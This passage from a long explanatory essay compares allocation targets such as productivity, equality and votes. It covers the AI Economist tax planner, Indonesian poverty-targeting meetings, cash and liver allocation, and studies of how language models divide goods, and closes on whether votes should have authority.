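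The workers learn too. Each one maximises a utility that rises more and more slowly with coins and falls with labour. The planner's main reward is productivity × equality, where productivity is the workers' total coins and equality is

1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini

for N workers. The extra factor makes equality exactly zero when one worker has everything. It looks like a technicality, but it can change the decision. With the plain Gini coefficient, policy Y scored 21.4 in the five-person example and Z scored 20. With the AI Economist's version, Y scores 19 and Z wins.

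The product also equals a sum in which each worker's coins are weighted by the worker's rank. With four workers, the weights are 2 for the poorest, 1.33 and 0.67 for the next two, and 0 for the richest. If the richest worker gains a coin that nobody else receives, the rise in productivity and the fall in equality cancel exactly. The richest worker's earnings therefore matter to this planner only through the taxes they bring in and their effects on other workers. Many people who approve of "balancing productivity and equality" might not approve of that. The score also doesn't account for how hard anyone works for the coins.

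The researchers tried a second reward, the sum of the workers' utilities, each weighted by one divided by that worker's income. They call it utilitarian, although Harsanyi's impartial planner would weight everyone equally.

In a simple economy where 100 workers each made a single decision, the network's taxes closely matched Saez's formula, as they should have. In the main layout of the building game, it did better than the formula on both rewards:

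| Workers | Gain in productivity × equality | Gain in weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 12% | over 8% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

The formula did worse because it assumes that one worker's response to taxes doesn't affect the others. In the game, a higher tax on the best builder's bracket led that builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although the tax didn't apply to them. A standard statistical estimate of the elasticity was about 0.87, but the researchers used about 3 because the formula worked best with that value. Its worse result was therefore not due to poor tuning.

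According to the 2022 paper, the network's taxes were neither progressive nor regressive, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets on either side. Tacchetti and colleagues instead describe them as regressive, with rates above 50% at every level and up to 80% on lower incomes. Either schedule would be hard to defend to voters, and the researchers say they can't give an intuitive explanation of the taxes.

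### What simulated workers leave out

Without instruction, high-earning workers learned the realistic tactic of shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low-tax brackets. The planner still came out ahead. But the workers couldn't hide income, leave the country or vote against the planner. They also had up to a billion training steps to learn how to respond to taxes. By contrast, the students in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment badly misjudged how a single tax would change behaviour in a two-player game.

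The researchers adjusted the game until incomes roughly matched the US distribution in 2018. Many different kinds of behaviour could produce that distribution, so the match is weak evidence that people would respond to new taxes as the game's workers did. Because the trade-off between equality and productivity depends on those responses, we can infer little about a real economy from the 12% gain in the game. The researchers also warn against applying their conclusions to the real world.

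One response is to fit the simulation to real data. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) did this for the Covid-19 pandemic in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, with planners for the 50 US states, Washington D.C. and the federal government. Each planner maximised a weighted combination of health and economic output, so the designers had to decide how much lost output is as bad as one death. The team also used simple policies that people can interpret, and these scored higher in the simulation than the policies governments had followed.

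More recent planners mostly differ in how they learn or in the simulated people. Zhang and colleagues tested their planner in the AI Economist's game in 2025, again with the goal of raising equality × productivity. Other projects that year used language models. In one version of *LLM Economist*, a language model proposes changes to a tax schedule based on current US brackets, workers with different personas adapt over a simulated year, and the model then proposes new changes. It reached about the same social welfare as Saez's formula. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a language-model planner that did better than the formula by raising equality without losing much productivity.

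These two results don't conflict, because the simulations differ and Saez's formula gives the best policy only where its assumptions hold. Neither result shows how real taxpayers would respond. Language models playing workers may sound more human than the AI Economist's simulated builders, but they don't necessarily react to a tax as people would. In 2025 Tacchetti and colleagues still described research on AI-designed policies as largely at the proof-of-concept stage, and the planner that Oin and colleagues published in 2026 also managed only simulated individuals. DeepMind's fund and pool games suggest a practical next step, in which paid human players would work under an AI-learned tax schedule and researchers would compare their output with the simulation's forecast.

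## Where have real allocation systems faced this choice?

Charities, governments and health services already use formulas and predictions to divide cash, food and organs. In a few cases, researchers have worked out what would have happened under a different target. Unlike the players in DeepMind's games, the recipients needed what they got. But their outcomes are harder to measure, and several of the comparisons rely on simulations or old records.

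### Formula or village meeting in Indonesia

Many poor people work informally and have no payslip, so a government that wants to send them money can't check their incomes. It can predict how poor a household is from things that are easy to see, such as its roof and whether it has a motorbike, or it can ask the neighbours. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared these methods in an experiment run with the Indonesian government.

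The experiment covered one neighbourhood in each of 640 villages, with an average of 54 households. A fixed number of households in each neighbourhood would receive a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3, or slightly more than a day's wage). The researchers assigned one of three methods at random:

- In 209 neighbourhoods, officials recorded 49 facts about every household, and a formula used them to predict how much its members consumed. The households with the lowest predictions got the money.
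- In 214 neighbourhoods, residents held a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, and the residents agreed where each household's name card belonged between "poorest" and "most well-off". The households at the poor end got the money.
- In 217 neighbourhoods, residents held the same kind of meeting, and the formula then chose among the households they had ranked lowest.

The researchers had already surveyed a sample of households about what they consumed. They counted an error if a household below a poverty line of about $2 per person per day got nothing, or if one above the line was paid. The table gives approximate results.

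| Outcome | Formula | Meeting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or wrongly left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Poorest half of the poor left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Complaints per neighbourhood in the comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Residents who said the list missed a poor household | 57% | 38% | 59% |

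The formula was slightly more accurate, but all three methods missed about half of the poor. The meetings' extra errors mostly concerned households near the poverty line. (The design also held the formula back. If it could have moved payments between neighbourhoods, its lead would have been about 6 percentage points.)

To estimate how the choice of method would affect poverty, Alatas and colleagues simulated a larger programme that paid 100,000 rupiah a month, as Indonesia's national scheme had done. The share of people in poverty fell from 33.9% to 31.5% under the formula and to 32.0% under the meetings. The meetings did slightly better on a measure that squares each person's shortfall below a lower poverty line, which gives extra weight to the very poorest. None of these differences between the two methods was statistically significant.

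Residents, however, clearly preferred the meetings. Taking part doesn't seem to be the reason, since residents were equally satisfied whether meetings were open to everyone or only to a handful of local leaders. They may have liked knowing that local people had decided, or they may have agreed more with the list.

There is good evidence that residents agreed more with the list from the meetings. Before the experiment, the researchers had asked residents to rank some of their neighbours in private. The correlation between these rankings and the final list was 0.51 under the formula and 0.75 under the meetings. The list from the meetings also matched people's ratings of their own poverty more closely, with a correlation of about 0.45 compared with 0.34 for the formula.

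The residents seem to have had a different idea of poverty from the government's. At the same level of consumption per person, they ranked widows as poorer, and households with well-connected relatives as richer. They also ranked large households as richer, perhaps because people who live together can share costs. These judgements are reasonable if poverty depends partly on how well a family could cope with bad luck. Residents' ignorance explains less of the gap, because their rankings contained information about consumption that the formula lacked.

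Leaders didn't use these meetings to steer money to their relatives. They and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to be paid under the meetings than under the formula, and meetings of leaders alone resulted in no more errors than open ones. But only one small payment was at stake, and Alatas and colleagues warn that people might learn to manipulate the process over time.

The meetings are only an approximate test of the vote target, because residents judged who was poor instead of voting for the division they wanted. But they look better than the formula as a way to spend a small welfare budget. They cost $110 per neighbourhood, including the residents' time, compared with $153 for the formula. There is little reason to use the combined method, which cost the most, was no more accurate than the meetings, and left residents about as dissatisfied as the formula did.

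### Models that vote on food donations

A village can rank its households in one meeting, but a charity that allocates a hundred donations a day can't hold a meeting about each one. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this in *WeBuildAI* by building a computer model of each participant's views and counting the models' predictions as votes.

They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When a shop has food about to expire, the charity's staff choose an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Staff often chose whichever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to send more food where need was greater, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so this could mean longer drives.

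The participants were staff, volunteers, donors and people who worked for recipient organisations. Each compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation. A learning algorithm inferred how much weight the person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then choose whichever they thought represented them better, the rule or the learned model.

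For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The charity's staff see the top options with an explanation of the scores and still make the final decision.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations and report that it distributed them more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants also considered it fair. The gain in equity probably came partly from how haphazard the old system was, so it doesn't show that voting is better than a formula written by an expert. Replaying old donations also can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

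Unlike the players in DeepMind's elections, these participants mostly weren't choosing their own payoff. A donor gains little from having the bread go to one food pantry rather than another. But volunteers benefit from short drives and recipient organisations from getting food, so it matters how many of each take part.

Suppose three models rank a poor, distant pantry first, a middling one second and a nearby, wealthier one third, while two models rank them in the opposite order. With 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, the distant pantry wins with 6 points, the middling one gets 5 and the nearby one gets 4. If one of the three models switched to the opposite order, the nearby pantry would win by the same score.

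Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants, of whom 15 completed all the individual sessions. Of those 15, five worked for recipient organisations, five were volunteers, three were staff and two were donors. Nobody chose these proportions to reflect how much each group had at stake. The people who eat the food had no models. The researchers explain that clients usually don't know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Those staff may know what their clients need, but they also have an interest in getting more food for their own organisation.

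### Do the poorest gain most from cash?

Both systems tried to direct help to people in need, which makes sense if the neediest people also gain the most from it. Researchers in Kenya tested whether this is true of cash.

The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages in western Kenya. It used thatch as a simple test of poverty, and 35% to 40% of households qualified. The money came in three instalments and equalled about three-quarters of an average household's annual spending. Similar households in other villages received nothing, which allowed researchers to measure the effect.

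Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, used machine learning to predict two things about 4,749 of these households. The first was how much each would consume per person without the money, and the second was how much the money would raise the household's total consumption. The predictions used 16 facts of the kind that welfare offices collect, such as family size and major possessions. The researchers made each household's predictions with a model trained only on other households, so the model couldn't simply memorise the results. (Niehaus is a co-founder of GiveDirectly.)

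They then compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most. A household could belong to both groups. The first group consumed 45% less per person than the second, but the money raised the second group's consumption by 64% more.

Family size was the best predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households gained more. Households headed by middle-aged people were more likely to be among those that gained most, while those headed by the young or the old were more likely to be poor. Households that had applied for a loan in the past year also tended to gain more, so some of them may have had good uses for money they couldn't borrow.

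Whether to favour the poorest depends on how much more a coin is worth to them. For small gains, the welfare that a transfer adds is roughly

W′(y) × Δ,

where Δ is the household's total gain, y is what each member would have consumed anyway, and W′(y) is the value of a little more consumption at that level. If a coin is worth the same to everyone, the group with the 64% larger gains is the better choice. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption, a coin is worth 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as much in the poorest half, which slightly more than cancels the larger gains.

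This calculation uses group averages, but a planner can choose households from both groups, and some households are both very poor and likely to gain a lot. Haushofer and colleagues therefore ranked households one by one by how much welfare the money would add. They tried a range of welfare functions, including one about as curved as the logarithm. Under every function, the planner chose at least as many households from the half that gained most as from the poorest half.

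The 2022 paper concludes that choosing recipients by poverty alone is generally unattractive, even for a planner who strongly favours redistribution. The version published in 2025 (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*) makes an exception for planners whose preferences are "extremely redistributive". A planner who follows maximin, for instance, would pay the poorest household first, however little it gained.

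The result also depends on what counts as a gain. On a survey index of food security, which asks about things like skipped meals, the poorest households seemed to benefit more. Haushofer and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the index is closer to a measure of food per person, while each household received the same sum regardless of size. When they used the household's total food consumption instead, helping the poorest again conflicted with helping those who would gain most.

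An allocator that targets gains also needs much better predictions than one that targets poverty. Simpler statistical methods chose somewhat poorer households but greatly overestimated how much those households would gain. A designer who trusted such a model might think the poorest always benefit most.

GiveDirectly didn't use the machine-learning rule to hand out money, so nobody knows how people would react to it. A family might find it easier to accept that its neighbours got money because they were poorer than because a computer predicted they would make better use of it. If every programme followed the same rule, the same households could miss out each time, perhaps because they are too old or ill to start a business. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to those who gain most from it while using other programmes to remove whatever prevents the poorest from benefiting. That seems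 right, but it only works if those other programmes exist.

### Livers, age and fair chances

Hospitals face a similar choice between the sickest patients and those who would benefit most, but they can't divide a liver. Since 2018, Britain has matched livers to patients nationally instead of within regions. NHS Blood and Transplant expected the change to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

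After the change, livers shifted from younger patients to older ones. Mortality rates became similar across age groups, and fewer people died soon after joining the waiting list. In one sense the scheme is arguably more equal, since age now makes less difference to a patient's risk of death. Its critics compare whole lives, and argue that equal death rates don't make up for the extra years a younger patient loses by dying.

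The alternative that people usually set against total benefit is an equal chance for everyone. For the two patients in the earlier example, a coin toss compares with the other rules as follows:

| Rule | Who gets the liver | Years gained within five years | Years gained over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest five-year gain | 65-year-old | 4 | 11 |
| Largest lifetime gain | 30-year-old | 1 | 36 |
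| Coin toss | Either | 2.5 | 23.5 |

A lottery usually gives up some benefit for fairness. Here it yields 1.5 fewer years than the five-year rule if we count only five years, but 12.5 more over a lifetime. These patients are invented, and the score may do better on real waiting lists, but the example shows that maximising an incomplete measure can do worse than chance on what the measure stands for.

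The scheme is hard to judge from its results over time because its workings have changed. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*, for about three months in 2020, because of Covid-19, hospitals could consider any of their patients for a liver offered to a named patient. In October 2022 the organisation updated the estimates behind the score. Such an update can change who comes first even if the target stays the same.

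Patients find the score hard to follow as well. In the joint response that PSC Support published in September 2025, patient groups called the calculation "complex and somewhat abstract" and said it wasn't clear how much weight each factor carried. They asked for independent experts to review it and warned that secrecy could encourage false beliefs about which groups lose out. They also wanted the findings of the patient and public consultation published. That consultation was part of the review, which is now complete. The British Liver Trust said the review would assess whether the scheme should continue in its current form.

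### How many applicants would people give up?

Liver patients know what they stand to lose, so their views on the score may partly reflect their own interests. In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (2023), Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues put a similar choice to people who mostly had nothing at stake.

GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food benefits, spent about $400 a day on Google ads in San Diego, where 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish. Under Google's default settings, only about 7% of the resulting applications came from Spanish speakers, because ads in Spanish cost more per application. In trials, they cost 1.4 or 3.8 times as much, depending on how Google placed the bids.

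With the more expensive method, spending the whole budget on English advertisements produced about 36 applications a day from English speakers and 3 from Spanish speakers. Spending it all on Spanish ones produced 7 and 13. If results change in proportion to spending, as the researchers assume, we can work out what it would cost to match the 23% share:

| Share of budget on Spanish advertisements | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Total |
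|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| About 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Reaching the 23% share therefore means about eight fewer applications a day, or a fifth of the total.

Koenecke and colleagues asked 1,532 American Democrats and Republicans to choose between pairs of options like these. About 630 saw trade-offs based on San Diego's costs, and the rest saw invented ones. After adjusting the sample to match the US population, the researchers estimate that 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred the option with the most applications when Spanish speakers were most expensive to reach. The figures were almost the same when Spanish speakers were cheaper to reach, at 26% and 46%.

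The answers to another question seemed to point the other way. Most people in both parties chose to help several English speakers (three or six, depending on the version) rather than one Spanish speaker. Koenecke and colleagues argue that people care about the overall balance between groups, which a question about one person can't measure.

Suppose someone values each English-speaking applicant at a and each Spanish-speaking applicant at b. Moving the whole budget to Spanish advertisements loses 29 English-speaking applicants and gains 10 Spanish-speaking ones, so the change is worth 10b − 29a. If that is positive, this person should want to move the whole budget, and if it is negative, none of it. Many respondents chose to move only part of the budget, so they weren't just adding up the value of each applicant.

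But the two questions may not have offered the same trade. The daily figures imply a loss of about three English speakers for each extra Spanish speaker, while the matching question about individuals asked people to give up six. Some respondents might accept losing three but not six, even if they had no special concern for balance.

The researchers also told respondents about the 23% figure, which may have made it look like the correct answer. Some respondents may have cared about language itself. When the researchers reversed the costs, so that English speakers were the expensive group, Republicans were still the most likely to favour the option with the most English speakers, though most Republicans didn't choose it.

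GetCalFresh has since changed its budget to bring its share of Spanish speakers roughly into line with the 23% benchmark. The survey gives that decision some support, but the researchers didn't have the resources to run it in Spanish or to seek out people who receive food benefits. Those people might have judged the loss of eight applications differently.

A count of applications also doesn't measure how much good the advertisements did. Some applicants would have found the programme anyway, and some need the food more than others. If Spanish speakers are less likely to apply without help, an advertisement may make more difference when it reaches one of them than when it reaches an English speaker. The option with fewer applications could then do more to feed people, and the conflict between equity and efficiency would be smaller than it looks.

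### Each method does best on its own measure

The advertising budget, the liver score and the Indonesian formula each maximise or predict something countable: applications, five-year survival and household consumption, respectively. Each measure captures part of how well people's lives go but leaves out other parts that the people affected care about.

An allocator can easily look better than it is when it is tested on the measure it was built around. Indonesia's formula, which predicted consumption, did best when researchers judged it by consumption, while the meetings did best when judged by the neighbours' views they expressed. A fairer test uses an outcome that neither method aimed at. In Indonesia, the closest thing to this was people's ratings of their own poverty, which favoured the meetings. However, residents probably draw on the same local idea of poverty when they judge themselves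 and their neighbours.

Satisfaction can't replace such a test. Indonesian villagers were happier with lists that contained slightly more errors by the government's standard, perhaps because the standard was too narrow. But people can only complain about mistakes they notice. Villagers know which neighbours are struggling, so their complaints can help show whether a list of names is accurate. A patient waiting for a liver never sees who else was on the list or how long those people would have lived, and so might misjudge the rule.

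## Which target do language models follow when they divide things?

The charities and health services in the last section chose what their formulas would predict or maximise. Someone who asks a general-purpose language model to divide a late parent's belongings among three siblings may not specify an aim, but the model will still propose a division, and every division serves some aims better than others. If millions of people use the same model, the way it tends to divide things becomes a common allocation rule that nobody chose. To identify these tendencies, researchers have given models small division problems and compared the answers with what each target would require.

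### Equal value and no envy

Many of these problems involve items that can't be split, such as a piano. A division is equitable if everyone gets the same value from their share, or as close to it as the items allow. It is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own, which was also Dworkin's test for a fair auction. Unlike equitability, envy-freeness doesn't require comparing one person's value with another's, only knowing how each person values the shares.

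*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example in which person 1 values items A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. The allocator may leave an item unallocated.

| Aim | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Value to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | C | A | 35, 35 | 70 |
| No envy | A | B | 45, 40 | 85 |
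| Maximin | A | B and C | 45, 65 | 110 |
| Largest total | A and C | B | 80, 40 | 120 |

The first two divisions each waste an item. Giving C to person 2 in the second row would take nothing from person 1, but person 1 would then envy person 2's share, which person 1 values at 55. No division of all three items is envy-free. The equal division is a case of levelling down, since both people do better under maximin.

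### What the models proposed

Hosseini and Khanna put ten problems to four models, 100 times each. The problems came from a 2007 questionnaire in which Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe asked people for the fairest way to divide a few items and, in some cases, a little money. The table shows the percentage of answers that met each standard. An answer can meet more than one.

| | Equal value | No envy | Maximin | Largest total |
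|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

People and the models differed most on equality. In one problem, three people could get items worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, with 5 units of money left over. Giving all the money to the second person brings everyone to exactly 45. About 55% of people found this solution, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none from the other two models. The equal division had a total value of 135, only 5 less than the highest possible total.

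These prompts asked for the fairest division. When the researchers asked for "an allocation" or the "most desirable" one instead, the models moved towards the payoff target. Three of the test problems had a single division with the largest total, and in all three, every model chose that division most often.

Some of the models may have failed to choose equal divisions only because they didn't find them. When Hosseini and Khanna asked the models to pick the fairest division from a menu, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it. In a menu where every division was unequal, Gemini picked the one with the widest gap 93% of the time.

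Even when told to equalise value, GPT-4o did so in only 3% to 37% of its answers, depending on the problem. In their explanations, the models handed out items one at a time to people who valued those items highly, which tends to produce a large total but seldom an equal result. Their answers also depended on details that should be irrelevant. Requiring a particular output format changed a model's most common division in three to seven of the ten problems.

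All four models have since been superseded, so these percentages describe only older models. The gap between composing a division and choosing one is still a useful warning for anyone testing a newer model, because a tester who uses only one kind of prompt can mistake a model's failure to find a suitable division for a moral preference.

### Does the pattern hold in larger problems?

Ten hand-made problems may not be representative. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, asked three models from 2024 to divide items "fairly" in tens of thousands of random problems, each with up to ten people and 30 items.

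A more lenient envy score removes the best item from the share that the most envious person envies, then calculates what fraction of the remainder's value their own share reaches, up to 100%. On this score, GPT-4o averaged 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 17%. All three reached 92% to 94% of the largest possible total value. The Nash product rule, which maximises the product of everyone's values, scored 100% on envy and reached 86% of the largest total. The models' divisions therefore left much more envy than the Nash rule's, while their totals were six to eight percentage points higher.

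Calling the items heirlooms and the people siblings made almost no difference. But Cookson and colleagues told the models to answer without reasoning, and the quickest method is to give each item to whoever values it most, which maximises the total value. A model that works through the problem first might do better.

The researchers also tried defining the envy condition and asking for a fair allocation that met it. The models' scores improved but still fell as fairness and total value conflicted more. When the researchers posed the same condition as a purely mathematical problem, with no mention of fairness or goods, GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores no longer fell as the conflict grew, but Claude's still did.

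If the designer can write the target as a formula, however, there is little reason to have a language model divide the items. The three-item example has only 27 possible divisions, including those that leave items unassigned, and a short program can check them all. Cookson and colleagues suggest leaving the division to an ordinary algorithm and using the model for what it does better, such as identifying from a description that two items are substitutes.

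### A leaderboard for allocators

In October 2025, Shi and colleagues published a leaderboard of 20 language models that allocated work. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned mathematics problems and factual questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The mayor could reassign a task if the first recipient failed. There were 63 runs of 50 tasks each.

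The score was efficiency multiplied by equality. Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the computing time they took. Equality was one minus the Gini coefficient. The researchers treated each assignment as a paid job, so equality depended on how evenly the mayor spread the tasks. The table compares some of the models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
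|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: recipients with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20) | 0.59 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.82 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (13th) | 0.53 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.42 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Two of the simple rules beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them. Skill in conversation didn't help much. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first on a popular chatbot leaderboard but ranked 13th and 19th here.

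Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian leaning, but their results only partly support this. The models did divide work unequally, but none reached an efficiency of 70, far below the 122 of the rule that followed returns. Several seem to have relied more on the test scores in the recipients' profiles than on the results they later saw, so they gave up equality for little gain in efficiency.

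The leaderboard also doesn't show what models do when nobody states a target. The researchers asked the models to share work "fairly and efficiently" and showed them the current Gini coefficient and returns after each task. They didn't specify how much weight to give equality, so the ranking partly reflects how closely each model's guess at that weight matched the researchers' formula. When the researchers threatened to penalize inequality, nearly all of the ten models they retested shared the work more evenly.

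### Who gets the kidney?

Some goods can't be shared out over many rounds. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, and compared the models' answers with people's answers in earlier studies. They presented the work at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026, according to Penn State's account of the study (Fetzer, 2026).

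The models mostly made the same choices as people when patients differed only in age or drinking habits, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices differed more from people's when it came to dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients with fewer dependents.

Larger differences appeared when traits conflicted. In one test, patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People usually favored the younger patient but made exceptions, for instance when that patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Under rules like these, no advantage on the other traits, however large, can outweigh a difference in age or drinking, whichever the model puts first.

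In harder cases, models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards. People cared more about time on the waiting list, which gives a patient a claim to fair treatment but has little to do with who benefits most. The models' answers were therefore closer to a payoff target.

The models also rarely showed indecision. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. That comparison is a little unfair, since one person asked the same question 60 times would probably vary less than a crowd does. A better test added the option of flipping a coin, which people chose regularly and the models hardly ever chose. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed little.

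Never using a coin toss isn't obviously a fault in a model. Diamond argued that a coin toss can be a fair way to settle equal claims, and a model that never uses one will let even a tiny difference decide the outcome every time. But Hosseini told Fetzer that people may flip coins to avoid responsibility, and a hospital has no reason to copy that.

Training on human decisions helped somewhat. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree, which is much easier to inspect. The trained models did learn to flip coins, but mostly in cases where the person had not, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

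### Judging a share and negotiating one

A model may also act for one of the people who receive a share. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that included GPT-5.6-Terra, which is much newer than the models in the kidney study. Each model took the place of one of four pirates dividing ten items and either judged whether its share was acceptable or decided whether to swap. The researchers also had 150 people's answers to the same questions.

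GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with people 61% of the time, less often than the small model Phi-4-14B, which agreed with them 67% of the time. People accepted shares that were only approximately fair about half the time, but the most advanced models almost never did. An envy-free division of whole items often doesn't exist, so a model negotiating for someone could reject a deal that the person would have taken. Models accepted over 80% of the available swaps that benefited both sides, while people accepted fewer than half. Some people swapped at their own expense to help someone else, which most models never did.

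Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the wording of the task largely determined which standard the models applied. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with an equal fraction of the total or with other people's shares. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered their own payoff, unless the division was already envy-free. A designer who changes the question may therefore change the target without noticing.

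In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two models negotiated for three rounds over how to divide intensive-care places, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight invented patients. One model received texts on an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or prioritarianism. The other received either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over medical need.

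Chaki and colleagues report that the final agreement could meet standards of fairness that neither model's proposal met. The guided model restored some access for patients whom its biased partner had neglected, but it didn't fully persuade that partner. Guided models also didn't consistently follow the theory they had been given. The experiment used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, so it is weak evidence about newer systems.

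The researchers connect these limits to Arrow's theorem, but the link is loose because the theorem concerns rules that use only rankings, whereas the researchers' fairness measures use the sizes of people's gains. A simpler explanation is that the ethical theories favour different divisions. The models then bargain over how much each theory counts, without any input from the patients, and the result may depend on which model concedes less.

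### Should a model match human choices?

Most of these studies penalise a model for departing from what people chose, so their standard is human agreement, a form of the vote target. The voters are usually outsiders, so they have no selfish reason to favour one patient or heir. But they also don't bear the consequences, and the kidney studies drew mainly on people from Western countries with no specified medical training.

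When people disagree, a model could match their choices by always following the majority, which ignores everyone else, or by reproducing the full spread of opinion. On the figures above, the second approach would send about one kidney in six to the patient most people would have passed over, and which patients benefited would depend on chance. Reproducing the spread makes sense for a model that simulates a survey. For one that advises a hospital, it seems better to follow Dickerson and colleagues' suggestion and show several defensible recommendations, with how much support each has.

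People's choices may sometimes be mistaken. In nearly all of Herreiner and Puppe's problems, the most equal division left at least one person worse off than necessary without benefiting anyone else. People who chose it may value equality enough to accept that loss, or they may not have noticed it. A model that picks a different division departs from human opinion, but an egalitarian and a prioritarian would disagree about whether that is a mistake.

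The kidney choices raise a similar problem. People gave lower priority to patients who drank, but a health service could reasonably decide that drinking should count only if it affects how well the transplant works. A model trained to match the public would then apply a judgement the service had rejected. Before treating such choices as a target, a designer could show people the consequences and ask for their reasons, as with the voters who misjudged the tax. If people still hold a preference after that, it deserves more weight than a first answer to a questionnaire.

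## Should participants vote on the target itself?

Researchers who compare an AI's choices with the public's treat public opinion as evidence of what a good division looks like. A vote can also have authority, meaning it settles what the allocator should do even if some people think the result is wrong.

Whether a vote has authority or is only evidence matters when the vote looks mistaken. Suppose 100 fishers vote for equal quotas, but an AI has good evidence that a different rule would leave each of them better off. If the vote is only evidence, the AI can set it aside. If it has authority, the AI can show the fishers its forecast and ask them to vote again, but it has to apply equal quotas in the meantime.

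People also risk more by stating their preferences when an AI treats their answers only as evidence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies the standards of voting theory to AI systems, including that nobody should end up worse off for having stated their preferences. An AI that uses preferences to pursue some other goal can easily violate this standard. If it aims for the largest total catch and learns that one fisher would keep working for a small share, it can give that fisher less.

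### Where would the authority come from?

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, bases the authority of votes on equality. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally.
2. People disagree about what that involves, and bias affects their judgement.
3. A society should therefore treat people as equals in a way that all of them can see.
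4. They can't see it in the decisions themselves, because those are what they disagree about. They can see it if everyone has an equal say.
5. A decision reached by equal say therefore has authority, even over those who voted against it.

If farmers vote on what an AI should aim for when it divides water, those who lose the vote can at least check that every vote counted the same, whereas those who lose water under the AI's formula have to trust its measure of welfare.

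Estlund (2009), in *Debate*, doubts that equality can justify this much. A coin toss gives everyone equal influence by giving no one any, but nobody would choose a tax system that way. Christiano answers that people who want equal shares of something also want more of it. Estlund replies that these are separate values. He adds that giving college graduates extra votes wouldn't have to mean that their interests matter more, because it could express a belief that they are better at judging what is good for everyone.

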